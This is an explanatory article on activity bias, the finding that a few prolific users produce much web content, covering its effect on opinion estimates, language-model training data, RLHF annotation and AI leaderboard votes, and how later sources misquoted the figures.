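A small group can also be better at the task than the crowd as a whole. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri tested this with fantasy football, where people manage imaginary teams of real Premier League players. Each week a manager names one player as captain, whose points count double. The researchers used earlier seasons to predict how well 61,635 managers would do in 2012/13, ranked them by that prediction, and then let groups of different sizes vote for a captain each week.

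The captains chosen collectively by all 61,635 managers earned about 280 points over the season, compared with 212 for the average manager's captains. Every group made up of the top 10,000 managers or fewer, which left out at least five-sixths of the crowd, earned more than 300. But 93% of the top 10,000 did not reach 300 points alone, so relying on one expert would usually have been worse than relying on a group.

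Goldstein and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose the best manager picks the better of two players 80% of the time, and each further manager is a little worse, down to barely above 50%. A majority vote is most accurate with 61 managers. Further managers still do better than chance, but they add more noise than information, and a large enough crowd does worse than the best manager alone.

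Professional forecasters show the same effect, though the method of selection matters. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) compares methods using forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the United States and the euro zone. The best method started with the whole panel and repeatedly removed the person whose departure most improved the group's past accuracy. About ten of the 40 forecasters remained, and their average squared error was 26% lower than the whole panel's. Ranking people by their entire past record gave no improvement, and one elaborate weighting scheme raised the error by 22%. Experts often share data and training, so their errors are correlated, and the most accurate individuals don't necessarily form the most accurate group.

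Even a randomly chosen small group can be more accurate than a larger one. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos showed in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate across a mix of easy and hard questions. When most people are wrong about a hard question, a larger group is more likely to vote for the wrong answer.

These results make it difficult to argue that a crowd is unwise because a few people dominate it. But they don't show that Twitter's top contributors were a wise few, because the researchers chose people for their accuracy, not their output. Accuracy is a fairly stable trait. In the forecasting tournaments studied in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at about 0.7 with their accuracy in the next. Participation can also indicate skill. In fantasy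 football, managers who had played in more seasons scored higher, although past scores were a much stronger guide. Nobody has a comparable record of accuracy for the people who wrote half of Twitter's content in 2009, and most tweets make no checkable prediction.

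## What the finding means for data used by algorithms, and how it was cited

The algorithms in the 2015 paper extract knowledge from posts and clicks. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper don't discuss training data, the examples from which a machine-learning program learns, but the finding matters there too, because a program that learns from posts normally counts posts rather than people. Baeza-Yates soon began to present the finding as a problem for algorithms in general.

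### Activity bias and its cycle

By May 2016 Baeza-Yates was calling the result "activity bias". The term appears in Bruns (2016), *Web Science and Biases in Big Data*, a media researcher's notes on a keynote that Baeza-Yates gave in Hannover. It reached more readers through *Bias on the Web*, an article by Baeza-Yates in the June 2018 issue of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. There, activity bias is the start of a cycle:

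1. A few people write much of the content.
2. Algorithms learn from that content and from users' clicks, and use what they have learned to rank pages.
3. People mostly see and click on whatever ranks high.
4. People who write something new draw on what they found, and their text becomes data for the next round.

Baeza-Yates gives the example of a blogger who searches for a topic, picks a few of the results and quotes them in a new post. The search engine has then influenced what the web contains about that topic. In a 2008 study, Baeza-Yates and colleagues found that about 35% of the content on the Chilean web was duplicated. This shows that people copy a lot, but not how much of the copying is due to search ranking.

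Top contributors can dominate what people see even without a ranking algorithm. On Twitter in 2009 they wrote half of the tweets and averaged about 21 times as many followers as other active users, so they supplied roughly 95% of all the tweets that reached followers' timelines. (This assumes that, within each group, people who tweet more don't have more followers. They probably do, so the figure is only approximate.)

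Baeza-Yates acknowledges that concentration also has a practical benefit. When most people want the same few pages, servers can cache them, which reduces traffic.

### How far the data can mislead

Suppose someone uses posts to estimate how many people hold a certain view. Top contributors are a share *p* of the people and write a share *c* of the content. A share *a* of them hold the view, compared with a share *b* of everyone else. If people express the view in proportion to how much they post, then

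share in the data = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

share among people = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

distortion = (*c* − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

On Twitter, 2.4% of active users wrote half of the tweets. If 70% of them held a certain view but only 40% of the rest did, the data would show 55% support, while the true share among active users would be 41%. The distortion of about 14 percentage points is the 30-point difference between the two groups multiplied by 0.476, the difference between the first group's share of tweets (0.5) and its share of users (0.024).

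If heavy and light users don't differ, there is no distortion, however few people do the writing. The exact size of the top group also matters little. Using Facebook's 6.8% instead of Twitter's 2.4% lowers the first factor only from 0.476 to 0.432. The distortion therefore depends almost entirely on how much the two groups differ, which Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper did not measure for opinions.

The formula leaves out differences within each group. With them included, the distortion is the covariance between people's post counts and their views, divided by the average post count.

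There is some evidence that heavy and light users of AI systems differ. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot assistant completed more of their tasks than the least active, for every type of request except finding a website. It also finds that the people in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, most resemble Copilot's heavy users. Estimates from WildChat of how often chatbots succeed for ordinary people might therefore be too high. Within WildChat, there was no clear difference between heavy and light users, but the dataset identifies people only by a scrambled network address, so one person may appear as several light users.

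### What reweighting can and cannot repair

If the data record who wrote each post, an analyst can divide the weight of each post by the number of posts its author wrote, so that each author counts once. A cruder method is to cap the number of posts per author. The table shows both methods applied to the example above, assuming that each top contributor wrote about 750 tweets and everyone else about 18.5, the averages in 2009.

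| Method | Top contributors' share of the weight | Share that seems to hold the view |
|---|---|---|
| Count every tweet | 50% | 55.0% |
| Count at most 100 tweets per person | 11.8% | 43.5% |
| Count each person once | 2.4% | 40.7% |

The cap removes most of the distortion but throws away 43% of the tweets. Counting each person once removes all of it and keeps the text, though the result can be noisier, because one person's only tweet now counts as much as another person's 750 tweets combined.

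Neither method can recover the views of people who never post. About 71% of Twitter accounts posted nothing in those three months. If 30% of their owners held the view, the share among all account holders would be 33%, but reweighting the tweets would still give 41%. Both methods also treat each account as a separate person, so a paid reviewer with fifty accounts would get fifty times the weight of an honest reviewer with one.

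Giving every contributor equal weight makes sense when the data are used to estimate public opinion. It could give worse results when a program is meant to learn facts from an encyclopaedia, because an experienced editor would count no more than someone who made one careless change.

### Text that trains language models

Developers train today's language models on web crawls, books, code and social media but usually don't publish the composition in detail, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Without those details, outsiders can't calculate how few authors wrote half of the text. Developers might struggle to do so too, since many web pages don't name an author.

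Training text from Wikipedia or Reddit probably reflects the imbalance of those sites, where a minority of users makes most of the edits and comments. How much this matters for a model depends on how much of its training text comes from each site and how the developers select and weight that text.

AI systems now produce similar imbalances. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and finds that a very active minority dominates posting, and commenting even more. If such text ends up in future training data, capping the amount used from each account may not help much, since one person could presumably run many agents.

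### Annotators and voters

Developers also train models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer that annotators prefer. An annotator who judges a thousand pairs has more influence than one who judges ten, unless the developers correct for it.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices developers have to make, such as how many annotators to hire and whether they should represent the wider population. Developers make these choices in very different ways, and their technical reports often give only partial reasons or none. One choice is whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. Removing them may get rid of careless workers, but it can also reduce the diversity of opinion that Surowiecki thought a wise crowd needed.

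Giving each annotator equal weight made little difference in at least one case. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports averages for several categories of comparison, calculated once with equal weight for each comparison and once with equal weight for each annotator. The two averages differed by less than one point in every category. This may be because the annotators did similar amounts of work, or because the busy ones judged much like the others. The check covered only 44 cases, so it is weak evidence about the much larger datasets that companies use.

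Public rankings of AI models raise the same problem, because anyone can vote as often as they like. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a site where visitors compare three-dimensional objects generated by AI models. By May 2025, 8,096 people had cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 votes per person and a mean of 15.2. Of these users, 61.6% had cast 1 to 10 votes, 34.7% had cast 11 to 50, and 3.7% had cast more than 50. The site's creators see this as broad engagement rather than concentration among a few "super voters".

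These figures don't settle the matter, because they show how many people were in each band but not how many votes each band cast. One can work out the limits:

- The top 3.7% are about 300 people with at least 51 votes each, so they cast at least 12% of all votes.
- The other users cast at least 42,000 votes between them, given the bands and the median, so the top 3.7% cast at most 66%.

Half of the votes could therefore have come from 3.7% of users or fewer, which would make the site about as concentrated as Amazon's film reviews. The votes could also be spread much more evenly. The creators could easily settle this by publishing the share of votes that the busiest users cast.

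Chatbot Arena, a widely cited ranking of language models, has released some data that would allow such a count. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used a log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024, in which a scrambled network address identifies each voter. They found that the same voters became harsher over time towards models that had not changed. For the same voter, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. However, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024, so the voters' rising standards seem to have had little effect on the ranking.

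The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) contain no voter identities, so researchers can't cap or reweight votes by voter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena removes duplicates and suspicious votes before releasing data, and that outsiders can't check the raw votes.

The concentration of votes among a few voters matters most when two models are almost equally popular. Suppose 51% of voters prefer one model to another, and 2.4% of voters cast half of the votes. The preferred model loses its lead if its support is just 2.1 percentage points lower among these heavy voters than among the rest. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

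### Who the authors are

Data can also mislead when they are unrepresentative, meaning that the people who wrote them differ from the population the data are used to draw conclusions about. *Social Data* (2019), a review of research on online behaviour, distinguishes "population biases", which are differences between a site's users and the people a researcher wants to study, from "behavioural biases", which concern what users do, including whether they post at all.

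Either problem can occur without the other. If a thousand students at one university each write one post, nobody dominates, but the posts are a poor guide to what pensioners think. Conversely, a few people could write half of a site's content and still match the country in age, sex and politics. Counting each author once would not make the students' posts more representative. For that, an analyst would need to know the authors' backgrounds and have at least some posts from pensioners.

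Much of the evidence on bias in language models concerns which populations the data represents rather than how much of it comes from a few authors. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that 42% of the content in a 2025 release of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was in English, followed by Russian at 6.5%. This is a serious imbalance for a model meant to serve the whole world, but it would be the same if every page had a different author.

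Researchers disagree about whom finished language models represent. Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Missing the Margins*, reviewed 211 papers on whether the models reflect particular demographic groups. Of these papers, 29% concluded that they do, 34% that they partly do and 32% that they don't. Papers that never defined which population they meant reached a favourable conclusion more often (45%) than those that explicitly studied the United States (22%) or the whole world (11%). None of these percentages measures how much a few prolific authors influence a model.

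### What others took from the paper

Surveys of bias in machine learning adopted much of *Bias on the Web* but mostly left out activity bias. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, list 23 types of bias. Their definitions of algorithmic, presentation, ranking and social bias closely follow Baeza-Yates's article, but activity bias isn't on the list. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2024), in *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, give a closer example, a shopping site where only some customers write reviews, so a system trained on the reviews favours active users. They call this self-selection bias and don't credit Baeza-Yates. Their example compares customers who write reviews with those who don't, whereas the 2015 paper is about inequality among the reviewers. *Social Data* cites Baeza-Yates on a related point,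 that rare cases are hard to study when a few common ones dominate the data.

The omission is understandable, since these surveys are mainly about unfair treatment of social groups, and heavy posters aren't a legally protected group. But a developer who worked through such a list could check a dataset for 23 kinds of bias without counting how many people wrote its content.

Baeza-Yates used the result again in a chapter he wrote with Leena Murgai for the textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024), edited by Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues. The chapter revises the 2018 article and renames activity bias "engagement bias". It connects the result to training data more directly than the 2015 paper did, stating that today's predictive algorithms rely on data from the web and typically amplify its biases unless someone intervenes.

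The chapter also includes a newer chart by Saez-Trumper, which suggests that the share of active Wikipedia users who create half of the content has risen in recent years, which would mean Wikipedia is becoming less concentrated. Reeves and colleagues found that each month's most active 1% made a growing share of article edits, which suggests the opposite. The two analyses may cover different periods or count different things.

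### How the figures changed

The Wikipedia figures changed most as people repeated them. The 2015 paper reports that the top 0.04% of registered editors made a third of the edits and, separately, that 2,005 people, less than 0.01%, created half of the articles. *Bias on the Web* combines these results into the claim that 0.04% of registered editors, or about 2,000 people, posted the first version of half of the entries. These numbers are inconsistent, because 0.04% of the 20.8 million registered editors is about 8,300 people.

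Later sources repeated the merged figure. Search Engine Journal's *Understanding Biases in Search & Recommender Systems*, a report on a 2019 keynote, states that 0.04% of editors produced half of the English entries. Werthner and colleagues write in their textbook that 0.04% of registered editors wrote the "first half of English Wikipedia". This wording sounds like a statement about the site's early years, and it credits people who started articles with writing them.

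The same chapter also misdescribes the earlier Twitter study by Wu and colleagues. It concludes that half of Twitter's users were following "a handful of celebrities", which confuses half of the attention with half of the users.

The Twitter data is from 2009, but Baeza-Yates's 2016 slides, the 2018 article and the textbook all date it to 2011. Wu and colleagues published their study in 2011, which may explain the error. Search Engine Journal gives the correct year.

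Reports of talks introduced other errors. In Bruns's notes, a small number of active users produce "a very substantial majority" of the content, but the paper's figure is half. Universiteit Leiden's *How biased information on the internet can influence research* gives nearly the right percentages, reporting that about 2% of Twitter users and 7% of Facebook users produce over half of the content, but it omits that these are shares of active users. It also mixes these figures with the claim that white Western men write most online reviews and Wikipedia entries, which the 2015 paper did not examine.

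The most misleading version is in TU Wien Informatics' *Bias in the Web*, a report on a lecture that Baeza-Yates gave in Vienna in 2017. According to the report, he said that only about 2% of Twitter accounts were actively tweeting and called this a "tyranny of the minority". But 29% of accounts tweeted during the three months of the study, and the 2% are the users who wrote half of the tweets. The lecture slides, which TU Wien Informatics also published, include the question of what percentage of users produce half of the content, so the mistake probably didn't come from them.

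Most of these errors would barely affect an estimate of the distortion, since it makes little difference whether the top group is 0.01% or 0.04% of users. The Vienna version is worse because it leaves out the other active users, who wrote the other half of the tweets. An analyst who believed they didn't exist would have no reason to reweight the data in their favour.
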